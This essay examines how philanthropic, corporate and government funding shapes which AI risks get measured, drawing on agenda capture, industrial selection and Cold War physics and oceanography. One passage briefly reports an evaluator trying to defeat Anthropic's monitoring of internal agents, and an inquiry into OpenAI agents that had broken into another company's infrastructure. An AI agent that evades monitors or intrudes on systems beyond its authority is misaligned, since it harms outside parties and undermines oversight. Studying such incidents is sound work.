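# How patronage steers which AI risks get measured and which are neglected

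## Who pays to measure AI risks, and the argument that follows

An AI evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. Evaluations range from exam questions that a computer marks within minutes to experiments on people that take months. AI companies consult the results when they decide whether to release a model, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to require such tests. Philanthropies, AI companies and governments pay for evaluations. None of them can fund a test for every danger, and their choices may leave some dangers well measured and others hardly measured.

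One of the most elaborate evaluations so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help untrained people with work that could lead to a biological weapon. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

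The models may still have helped. People who had them got further through the individual steps, and a pooled estimate put their success on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the others, though the data fit anything from a quarter less success to 2.6 times as much. The team had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Results also depend on the method. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Results also go out of date quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the Cambridge trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong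 advice and that models from 2026 are more accurate.

Slow effects on ordinary users require a different kind of study. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with artificial characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how far the chatbots had become part of daily life, whether people used them for company and how readily people confided in them. Those who kept up heavier use reported lower well-being, and the link was mainly explained by spending less time with other people in person. The associations are small. Participants were not assigned to use the platform, so the survey cannot establish causation, and more than 60% of the original sample did not take the second survey. The researchers also could not see whether Character.AI had changed its models or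 moderation rules during the year.

The two studies were limited by different things. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an evaluation nonprofit whose researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, about $9,000 in total, excluding salaries and all other costs. A larger grant might have paid for more waves of the survey, but it would not by itself have let them see inside the platform.

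### Who evaluates, and who pays them

AI companies do much of the risk measurement themselves. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, usually publishes a system card with a new model to report its tests and their results. Tests that a developer runs on its own model are called first-party evaluations, and those run by an outside body are called third-party evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between them. Developers know their systems from the inside but have a stake in the results, whereas outsiders may have no such stake but mostly get the same access as any customer.

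Brundage and colleagues put the dedicated outside workforce at only a few hundred full-time staff, spread over a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. The nonprofits include METR, Apollo Research (which focuses on deception by AI models) and SecureBio (biological risks). The best-known government bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University researchers also run evaluations, generally without privileged access. These groups often work together. For example, AISI built the test in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) with SecureBio.

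Developers pay for first-party work, and taxpayers pay for the government institutes. Brundage and colleagues report that third-party organisations generally rely on some combination of philanthropy and payments from developers. University researchers can receive money from all of these sources at once. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) acknowledges support for the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo from three US federal agencies, the MacArthur Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others.

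The biology trial had mixed backing as well. Its grants came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body; Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it, and they thank staff at six AI companies for help with design and operations.

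Developers use the results to decide what to release. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that frontier developers have tied deployment to capability thresholds, so a model that tests as more dangerous is supposed to have stronger safeguards before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside tests by the British and American institutes have found problems before launch that developers then fixed.

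The EU AI Act obliges companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two further duties. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for such models must bring in qualified independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but signatories are presumed to comply with the Act. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute's safety requirements. The companies' own promises are looser. OpenAI's framework provides for third-party evaluation "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for it "as appropriate".

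A regulator can enforce a rule about a risk only if somebody has worked out how to measure that risk. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, describes a $200,000 grant to the nonprofit Apart Research to test whether AI systems manipulate people. The EU AI Office needed the resulting measures before its new enforcement powers took effect in August. The donor's choice of topic helped determine what a public authority could act on, and another donor might have chosen differently.

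### What patrons supply besides money

A patron is whoever supplies the money, computing power or access that research needs. Philanthropies, companies and government bodies are the patrons that matter for AI evaluation, and they offer different things.

Companies control access to their models. Some evaluators get little more than a connection to a model before its release. The deepest access goes to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that watches the company's internal AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI to find out how its agents had broken into another company's infrastructure. According to Charnock and colleagues, the visitors to OpenAI could not query the model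 involved. Both the visits and their limits depended on the company's consent.

Companies also supply computing power, often as credits for their services. Without it, an evaluator with staff and a mandate may still be unable to run large tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews twelve African evaluation projects, all of which relied on time-limited resources such as research grants and provider credits. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. Even better-off evaluators in rich countries generally have a fraction of the developers' computing budgets.

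Governments mainly add legitimacy. They can make a test compulsory, accept its result as proof of compliance, or write the guidance that other evaluators follow. AISI reports that an international network of government institutes has completed its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Governments can also buy computing power, and some negotiate deeper access to models than nonprofits usually get.

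Philanthropies can pay for computing time, but they cannot grant access to models or pass laws. Their grants also confer a different kind of legitimacy, because an evaluator funded by them can truthfully say that the company it is testing does not pay its staff. The strength of that legitimacy depends on where the philanthropist's own money comes from.

### The argument in five premises

The biology trial had good protection against a funder biasing its result. The team registered its plan in advance, and the people who assessed the participants' samples did not know which group had produced them. These precautions don't explain why this question got $1.9 million and some other question did not. The argument that follows is about that choice, which would matter even if every published result were sound.

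1. Patrons change what a field studies even when they alter no result. This would be false if researchers whose patron changed its priorities went on studying the same questions as comparable researchers whose patron did not.
2. Money for AI evaluation comes from few, linked sources. A full account of the money that turned up many funders of similar size, with separate wealth, staff and advisers, would refute this.
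3. Measurement covers AI risks unevenly. This would be false if evaluators already divided their effort among risks roughly as a defensible baseline would, for instance in proportion to the harm each risk could do.
4. The concentration causes part of the unevenness. This would be false if evaluators with quite different funders neglected the same risks to the same degree, because those risks are harder to measure or interest researchers less.
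5. The resulting gaps are worse than those a wider funding base would leave. Evidence that a more varied set of funders neglects risks just as serious, or more serious ones, would refute this.

The conclusion is that AI evaluation needs a wider, more pluralistic funding base, in which funders differ enough in money, judgement and interests that one may pick up risks another leaves out. A longer list of donors would not be enough, because ten foundations that take advice from the same few people may well pass over the same risks, and adding an eleventh would change little.

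Several writers on AI evaluation have already reached similar conclusions. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* explicitly calls for a wider funder base. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public institutes legally insulated from the companies whose systems they test. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to fund the work, and proposes that frontier companies pool their money in a common assessment fund. These proposals address different problems. A pooled company fund could remedy biased results by stopping developers from choosing and paying their own examiners, but the money would still come from a single industry, and so perhaps would the ideas about what to test. Brundage and colleagues review several payment models, including insurers and levies, and recommend none of them until there is more research.

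Some of the argument's premises could be true while others are false. Funding could come from few sources and measurement could be uneven without one having caused the other. Some risks are slow to study whoever pays, such as the effects of five years of chatbot use. Uneven measurement could also be sensible, since some risks may deserve more attention than others. The claim that measurement is uneven therefore needs a baseline, a stated division of effort to compare the actual one with. A risk is neglected if it gets less measurement than the baseline would give it, so people who disagree about the baseline will disagree about which risks are neglected.

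Premise 1 supplies a mechanism. Frontier AI evaluation is a young field that has not yet had many changes of patron, whereas physics, oceanography and medicine have. If patrons in older fields influenced which questions researchers asked but not the answers they reached, which is roughly what agenda capture means, it is more believable that patrons do the same in AI, though this would not show that they have. Premise 4 has to show that with evidence about AI itself, and its claim is only that concentration explains part of the pattern.

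Premise 5 compares the present gaps with those that a wider funding base would leave, since every funding system leaves some. Many small funders might fund whatever was in the news, or spread their money so thinly that nobody could afford an eight-week laboratory trial. Widening the base would also duplicate work and mean more applications for evaluators who are already short of time. The present gaps would have to be worse than the alternative by enough to justify these drawbacks.

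## Agenda capture and what it is not

Agenda capture happens when a patron's interests or beliefs shift a field's choice of questions away from a stated baseline, whether or not any result changes. Anyone who alleges it has to state that baseline and show that the field would have studied a different mix of questions without the patron. The patron need not intend the shift. A philanthropist who sincerely thinks one danger is far greater than the rest can capture an agenda as thoroughly as a company protecting a product.

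Result bias occurs when a patron's interests shift a study's findings. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* compared papers published in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. Findings favoured the food industry in 55.6% of the papers with industry involvement and in 9.7% of a random sample of the others. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises work by Fabbri and colleagues, who looked instead at the topics of projects that food companies sponsored. About 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% highly processed food. All the exercise studies could be correct. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) give that name to funding and sharing research that is accurate, and often good, but misleading on something important.

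The two problems overlap more than the examples suggest. *The Science for Profit Model* describes companies that fund sound research whose focus guarantees a "safe" outcome. A company that funds only such research will get favourable findings without distorting any of them, so some of the gap between 55.6% and 9.7% may come from the choice of question.

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to the truth but also stand to gain from a particular answer. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Editors with recent ties to companies that own social media platforms handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of the published papers disclosed those ties. Such an editor may still judge every manuscript fairly. Replacing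 the editor would remove the conflict but might not change what researchers submit.

Regulatory capture occurs when a public authority comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a conference that drug makers convened on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate heart drugs. The companies arranged for the chair to be a researcher who favoured a quick, cheap test. If the FDA had adopted that test to please the companies, it would have been captured. Even if the FDA had done nothing, the conference could still have changed what cardiologists studied.

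Censorship stops people from asking a question or publishing the answer. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US government has biased the science of illegal drugs mainly through legal restrictions on research. Agenda capture can leave everyone legally free to study what they like, but they still have to find funding.

Ordinary priority-setting is harder to separate from capture, because every funder has to choose. During the pandemic, the American and British governments, among others, awarded extra money for COVID-19 research extraordinarily quickly. Wang (2025), in *On the unfairness of the “fair-share principle” for health research*, notes that some scientists complained of "covidization" and feared for work on other diseases. Few people would call the initial response capture, since a new infection killing people worldwide deserved more research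 by almost any standard, but whether the shift went too far depends on the standard used.

### Undone science and well-ordered science

Sociologists and philosophers have each proposed a way to describe what a field should study but doesn't. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) define undone science as research that nobody funds or finishes but that social movements or civil society groups identify as worth doing. They argue that because elites set the agendas of public and private funders, and research is expensive, knowledge tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They call this "only a tendency" because funders differ, elites fall out with one another, and some projects need no outside money.

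One of their cases is a dispute over industrial chlorine around the Great Lakes. American and Canadian regulators restricted chlorinated chemicals one at a time, after detailed proof that each one did harm. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the two countries, wanted to treat the whole class as dangerous. They argued that nobody could ever test all the chlorinated products, by-products and breakdown products, which numbered in the tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands. If so, more money for testing would have supported a method that could never cover them all. They wanted systematic work on alternatives to chlorine, which the industry had neglected during a century of investment in chlorine.

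Groups also disagree about which research is undone. In a British breast cancer charity, very few of the women interviewed wanted any say over research priorities, while a marginal part of the wider movement wanted more work on environmental causes. Some activists, such as animal rights groups, campaign to prevent research. Calling research "undone science" therefore means that some group wants it, and somebody still has to judge whether the group is right to want it. A risk can also be neglected without any group asking for research on it, for instance because the people it would harm have not organised or do not know about it.

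The philosopher Philip Kitcher considers society as a whole. He calls science well-ordered when it pursues the lines of research that ideal deliberators would choose. *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the steps. People with different preferences learn the relevant facts, take one another's needs seriously and agree as far as they can on which problems matter and how much. Impartial experts then estimate the chances of progress on each problem. A disinterested arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the deliberators vote. This procedure is hypothetical, and science policy only has to reach the decisions it would have produced.

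In *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (2019), Larroulet Philippi objects that nobody can know what those decisions would be. The deliberators represent every perspective in the human population, including those of people not yet born, and they must produce a full list of projects with a level of support for each. By comparison, John Rawls's imagined deliberators only had to pick principles of justice from a short list, knowing nothing of their own circumstances, and philosophers still argue over whether Rawls worked out their choice correctly. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (2013) goes further, arguing that there is no reason to adopt the ideal at all.

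The objection seems right about complete agendas, but a claim of capture often doesn't require one. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people can recognise a reduction in injustice without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Similarly, one can sometimes tell that a field should do more on a topic without knowing exactly how much.

### Three baselines

An expected-harm baseline divides effort among risks according to each one's probability multiplied by its severity. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, defend a version for medicine: where diseases are about equally tractable, each should get research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. In the figures they use, malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis made up 21% of the global disease burden but received 0.31% of health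 research money. A new drug cost around $800 million to develop and most of the patients could pay almost nothing, which could explain the gap without any hostility to the topic.

Wang argues that even in medicine, funding research in proportion to the burden of disease is a poor rule. In 2019 back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the global burden, measured in healthy years lost, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. The rule would give them nearly equal funding, although malaria and tuberculosis kill people and back pain does not. The rule also ignores the cost of research. It is harder still to apply to AI, because there are no mortality data for catastrophes that have not happened, and a small change in an assumed probability can reorder the whole list of risks.

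The second possible baseline is what an informed public would choose. One practical version of this ideal, which is Kitcher's, is a citizens' panel with time and expert advice. The panel might give extra weight to harms to children or to people who never agreed to the risk, a concern that a sum of expected damage can miss. The experts who brief the panel might also sway its judgment.

Another possible baseline, which appeals to people who value scientific autonomy, is what researchers would study if money came without conditions. But whoever pays for researchers' training partly shapes what they are curious about, and the historians Paul Forman and Daniel Kevles have disagreed over whether American physics had a natural course from which military money could divert it. Researchers also have their own reasons to avoid a topic, such as low prestige or data that takes a long time to collect.

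The same portfolio can look balanced by one of these baselines and badly skewed by another. The figures below are invented.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Emotional dependence on chatbots | Money that would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Expected harm | 65% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Informed public | 35% | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Unconstrained researchers | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

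Judged by expected harm, this portfolio is nearly right, though it slightly neglects biological weapons. An informed public would choose to give biological weapons far less and emotional dependence more than three times its current share.

### How patrons change the agenda

Patrons influence research most directly through the choice of projects. A patron issues a funding call, which publicly invites applications for money to work on topics it names, and people with other ideas apply elsewhere or rewrite their proposals. The social media study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues gives some idea of the possible effect. In it, 49% of the papers had an author with recent ties to a platform company, so if the companies had been indifferent to topic, about half the papers on each topic should have had such ties. That was roughly true of mental health, political behaviour and network analysis. Ties were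 more common in research on misinformation sharing, which leaned towards experiments on people who share false headlines, and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms.

This pattern would suit companies that prefer to see users blamed rather than products, but the data cannot show whether the companies changed what researchers wanted to study or picked researchers who already wanted to study the same things.

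Patrons' choice of whom to support could be powerful because they often back the same people repeatedly. Only 21% of the authors had ties to the companies, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties. It is unclear whether the support made them prominent or their prominence attracted the support.

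Applicants also anticipate what patrons want, which leaves little trace because nobody records the proposals they decide not to write. The closest evidence in Frickel and colleagues comes from interviews with 41 researchers at leading American universities. When activists targeted a researcher, colleagues took it as a warning. Some alcohol researchers avoided trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, because they expected an outcry. This pressure came from campaigners, but a researcher who has watched a colleague lose a grant could easily draw a similar lesson. Asking researchers about it may not help much, since *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that they can be unaware of outside influences on their own agendas. The paper also notes that studies disagree on whether ties to industry skew academic research at all.

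Training makes these choices last, because students join the laboratories that can pay them and learn to work on those laboratories' questions. If a topic loses its funding, it may lose its teachers some years later, and a new patron would then have to pay to train researchers before it could pay for results.

A patron that controls access can limit the agenda without funding anyone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how social media companies have supplied data about what users do but very little about how the platforms rank and recommend content. Outside research has therefore concentrated on users. In one collaboration, Meta is to give four laboratories data about teenagers on its platform but bars them from requesting the content those teenagers saw. The laboratories would be unable to detect the effects of particular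 content, however good their methods. Companies can also hold back what their own staff find, because employees generally need approval to publish.

Measurement can also influence funding. Dave and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores already steer research, and they think it plausible that scores also affect where funders put money and which failures regulators notice. A risk that already has a test is easier to put in a grant proposal, and the grant then pays for more tests of it. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) makes a similar argument about large AI systems for science, predicting that questions outside their agenda will become "slower, less visible, and less fundable". Both arguments are mostly about what could happen. In one suggestive detail from the social media papers, work on misinformation sharing drew half as many citations per paper as work on platform dynamics,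 but there were nearly twice as many papers on it, so the citation totals were similar.

### Selection without corruption

Funders can change a field by choosing which researchers to fund, even if money never influences anyone's judgement. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, and their main case is the heart drugs that the conference was about. In the 1970s and 1980s, some cardiologists believed that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the problem worse, and the Harvard team tested them by counting deaths. Two enthusiasts, Joel Morganroth and Winkle, measured whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks rather than years.

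Drug companies funded the enthusiasts. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled the contracts. Morganroth, whom they funded, kept recommending the same methods as before. Researchers with industry support published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels, and the quick measure became standard even among people the companies did not fund. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

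Researchers could correctly answer whether a drug steadies the heartbeat and still leave doctors with a false belief about whether it keeps patients alive. In this case, the whole profession's error began with the choice of question.

To rule out unconscious influence, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whose judgement money could not affect. The researchers compare two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. Each researcher uses slightly different methods, some of which favour the worse treatment. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour that treatment strongly enough. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field, most likely someone who runs many trials.

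Even modest company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect disappeared if everyone began with the same methods, because the company then had nobody to select. Adding an independent funder that rewarded the most productive researchers made the problem worse, because company money had helped to make the researchers it chose productive. An independent funder that disregarded company-funded trials improved the outcome.

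Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, criticise the assumption that the company knows in advance whose methods will suit it. In their simulation, the company has to learn this from results, and it still shifts the consensus. A funder that allocates money at random seems to counteract the company's influence. They also doubt that a real funder could reliably disregard company-funded work, because researchers disclose such funding poorly. These simulations show that honest researchers are not enough to protect a field, but how strong the effect is in any actual field is an empirical question.

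### One hundred research groups

The same process can work on topics. Suppose 50 research groups study risk A and 50 study risk B. Each round, a patron funds A groups at twice the rate of B groups. The funded groups grow and replace the rest, so the total stays at 100. The ratio of A to B doubles every round, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. After three rounds, 89% of the groups study A, although nobody has changed their mind.

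If the patron favours A by a factor *r*, the ratio of A to B after *t* rounds is the starting ratio multiplied by *r* to the power *t*. A mild preference reaches the same ratio as a strong one, but takes more rounds. From a 1:1 start, a patron that funds A groups at 1.2 times the rate of B groups passes 8:1 in the twelfth round.

The example assumes that one patron supplies all the money and never changes its preference, that groups without funding close, and that new groups take up the topic of the groups they grew from. Real fields usually change more slowly. If only a fifth of the groups turn over each round, A's share is about 60% after three rounds instead of 89%, though it keeps growing. Tenured staff and unrestricted university money slow this turnover. Groups that switch topics to follow the money would make A grow faster.

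Whether a second funder helps depends on how it divides its support. Suppose it fills half the places each round and splits them equally between A and B. A then reaches 63% after three rounds and levels off at about 64%. If the second funder instead supports A and B in proportion to the groups that already exist, A reaches 73% and continues towards 100%, because a funder with no preference of its own passes on the patron's preference.

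### Hard cases

If the patron is right that risk A is eight times as harmful as risk B, then judged by expected harm, the patron has moved the field to where it should be, and this is not agenda capture. It might still be capture if judged by what an informed public would choose. But estimates of harm come partly from groups that the patron funds, and with 11 groups left on risk B instead of 50, researchers are less likely to notice if B is worse than everyone thought. It would be prudent to keep more people on B than the current estimate justifies, and to check that estimate against work that the patron did not pay for.

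Now suppose a patron creates a field that nobody else would pay for. It adds 300 new groups on risk A to the original 100, while risk B keeps its 50, so the ratio is again 8:1. B is worse off if the baseline is its share of the groups, which has fallen from a third to a ninth, but not if the baseline is the amount of research on it. Blaming the patron for neglect of B seems unfair unless its money drew people away from B, which one can check by counting the B groups over time.

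A funder with lopsided priorities may make a field's overall effort more balanced. Wang cites an analysis that found the World Health Organization devoted 87% of its budget to infectious diseases between 1994 and 2007, far more than their share of the disease burden. The analysts called this a misalignment, but drug companies were neglecting many infections of the poor, so the organisation's focus on infections may have made the world's total effort more even. A baseline for a field should therefore be compared with all funders' combined spending.

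The last case is a patron who shares the researchers' beliefs. When capture is raised, funded researchers often reply that they held their views long before the money arrived, and Morganroth could have truthfully said the same. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* compares industry sponsorship to a megaphone, which amplifies interests that already align with the sponsor's. Philanthropies can do this too, even with no product to protect. If all 100 groups had studied risk A from the start, a patron who also cared about A would not have changed what the field studied, and the field would be narrow without being captured. If only half had studied A, the patron could remake the field by funding that half, even though every researcher remained sincere. Asking researchers whether money changed their minds therefore cannot settle whether the field was captured.

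## Military money and American physics and oceanography after 1945

Premise 1 holds that patrons change what a field studies even when they alter no result. Historians have tested it most closely on American physics after the Second World War. In the 1930s, universities, foundations and a few companies funded most academic physics. By 1949, nearly all the research money came from the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether physicists would have asked different questions with other funders, but nobody in the dispute accuses the physicists of reporting false findings.

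### How the armed services became patrons

Radar and the atomic bomb had persuaded military officers that fundamental research mattered to national security, and they wanted it to continue in peacetime. A civilian foundation might have funded this research, but President Truman vetoed the first proposal for what became the National Science Foundation because it would have been too independent of federal oversight, as the mathematician Hyman Bass recalls in *Interview with Hyman Bass* (2025). Congress did not create the foundation until 1950. In the meantime, the Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, signed contracts with universities, as did the other services and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, puts federal spending on research and development at about a billion dollars a year by the late 1940s, mainly through the Department of Defense and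 the AEC. The Korean War then raised spending permanently.

These patrons gave scientists considerable freedom. The Office of Naval Research spent half its research money on nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today's *Cold war science*. The AEC was sometimes even more permissive. In 1948 its scientific advisers thought physics needed only one particle accelerator of a new, more powerful class, but the AEC built two to protect physicists' morale. Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, a lecture at MIT, also describes a 1951 memo in which the AEC calculated how many accelerators to build by counting the nuclear physicists eager to use one and dividing by five. The agency evidently wanted a reserve of trained people at least as much as particular discoveries. In 1953 three-quarters of the physicists who had finished their doctorates with AEC support went to work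 for the AEC.

Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, traces the postwar expansion of university physics to discussions in 1943–45. At Harvard in late 1944, the physicist Edwin Kemble argued that research on atomic structure had reached diminishing returns and that nuclear and solid-state physics were more promising. He wanted more theorists, new buildings and money to run a cyclotron (an early particle accelerator), and defended the expense partly on grounds of "future national safety". So Harvard's physicists wanted to move into nuclear physics before the armed services offered them a postwar contract, although they had already learned from the war which arguments were likely to raise money.

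### What the 96% counts

The historian Paul Forman calculated that military sources supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Kaiser repeats the figures without defining "military". Forman almost certainly counted the AEC, because it paid for the largest accelerators and the remaining 4% could not have covered them. By that definition, military money funded even a Berkeley physicist who was looking for new particles with no weapon in mind. The percentages also cover only research funds. Universities still paid professors to teach, and a theorist who needed little beyond a salary could largely do without military money.

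The figures therefore show who could refuse to pay for an experiment, but not how many experiments served a military purpose. Physicists at the time thought the number was large. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that a high proportion of American physicists' working hours over the previous fifteen years had been related "in one way or another" to national security. That wording could cover both work on a radar set and a course in electromagnetism for naval officers.

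### Forman's argument

Forman's 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics* covers the years from 1940 to 1960. Quantum electronics is the field that produced the maser and the laser, devices that amplify microwaves and light by making excited atoms release their energy in step. The argument has four parts:

1. Agencies with military purposes supplied nearly all the research money.
2. Physicists worked on things those agencies could use, such as microwave devices, masers and lasers.
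3. Physicists came to value technical mastery over understanding, while telling themselves otherwise. In a passage that Kaiser quotes, Forman writes that they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had".
4. This work displaced research into fundamental problems, and so military money distorted physics.

The second claim has good support. While Charles Townes, one of the inventors of the maser, was negotiating a contract with the Air Force, the Office of Naval Research asked him to organise a conference on the technological uses of quantum resonances. According to Physics Today, the organisers called it "Quantum Electronics", so the field got its name from a conference the Navy had requested. Seidel (1988), in *How the Military Responded to the Laser*, quotes an assessment from the early 1960s that nearly every agency in the three services supported laser work or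 talked of doing so.

However, the military and the scientists often wanted the same thing. Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* describes how the military and scientists who studied molecules by their radiation were both looking for sources of shorter microwaves. The military also paid for work that companies would not fund because most civilian uses of lasers were too risky. Some of quantum electronics therefore added to physics and may not have displaced any other research.

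Forman needs evidence of displacement to support his fourth claim. One plausible mechanism is competition for scientists. White (1950), in *Research and National Security*, observed that the scientists most in demand for applied projects were very often the ones best prepared to do fundamental work. A physicist working on radar had less time for the foundations of quantum theory. White described this conflict of needs but did not measure how much fundamental research the country lost.

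Some fundamental research flourished with military money. Robert Dicke led a group at Princeton that tested theories of gravity. In *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016), his former student, the cosmologist James Peebles, recalls that the military seemed comfortable with whatever the group wanted to investigate. Its members often tried a speculative idea first and told the funders afterwards. When physicists at Lincoln Laboratory, a defence laboratory run by MIT, needed a stronger transmitter for a gravity experiment, the director telephoned an Air Force general to ask for $500,000, and the general agreed.

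Peebles's account comes from a group that received the money, and groups that failed to get any have left fewer memoirs. The military could also withdraw the freedom it gave researchers. The Air Force had supported gravitation research through its own laboratory in Ohio since 1956, but this ended in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which tied defence research money to military relevance. Still, Forman's thesis does not easily explain why the military funded work on general relativity at all.

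### The replies of Kevles and Bromberg

Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990 that saying military money distorted physics requires an undistorted physics for comparison, which he thinks doesn't exist. The physics of the 1930s can't serve because it had patrons too, among them the philanthropists who paid for the great telescopes. Kevles instead describes physics as flourishing and becoming more diverse under military patronage. In his account, high-energy particle physics grew along with the branches directly useful to national security, such as microelectronics, and the whole discipline became part of the national security research network.

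This reply defeats the idea that physics had a natural course, but a critic can do without that idea. Seidel argues that the services' "cash and crash" approach, together with rivalry between them, moved laser work too early from research and exploration to development and scaling-up. Somebody who wanted nothing from physics except working laser weapons could make the same complaint. The baseline in that case is the patron's own goal, and no undistorted physics comes into it. (The case is also a warning about counting patrons, because the rivalry pushed all the services in the same direction.)

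Joan Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on physicists' papers to show that scientists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that Forman's side treated as exemplary, worked on military devices and fundamental questions at the same time. The main example is Marlan Scully, who worked with Air Force weapons laboratories on uses of lasers and also did extensive research on the foundations of quantum theory. Each kind of work contributed to the other. Scully says much the same in a statement for the National Academy of Sciences, explaining that the quantum nature of light limits how pure a laser's beam can be, so improving the theory of light was partly the same project as improving the laser.

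Bromberg's evidence shows that a physicist could take up devices without giving up fundamental questions, which rules out a crude version of the displacement claim. It is weaker evidence against a displacement claim about the whole field. Scully was unusually successful, and less gifted or less energetic colleagues may have had time only for the work their contract specified. His career also began in the 1960s, after the two decades that Forman's article covers.

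Forman's claims that physics depended on military money and that the military contributed to the growth of quantum electronics still stand. His claim that military funding displaced fundamental physics remains unproved. Kevles is right to ask for a baseline, and Bromberg has shown that hours spent on devices cannot simply be counted as hours lost to theory. The dispute has lasted partly because it carries moral weight. The historian Audra Wolfe wrote in the online magazine Berfrois that scholars still "trade barbs" over Forman's word "distorting".

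### The Navy and the ocean

Oceanography is a better case for the premise, because we can name particular questions that the field did not pursue. Naomi Oreskes's book *Science on a Mission* (2021) follows three institutions, Woods Hole in Massachusetts, Scripps in California and Lamont in New York, from the 1930s to the end of the century. A review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, describes prewar American oceanography as obscure and poor. Its practitioners mostly worked in shallow coastal waters, and the Norwegians, British and Germans led the field. Then the Navy needed to find enemy submarines and hide its own. For several decades the Office of Naval Research was the only patron of oceanography in the United States.

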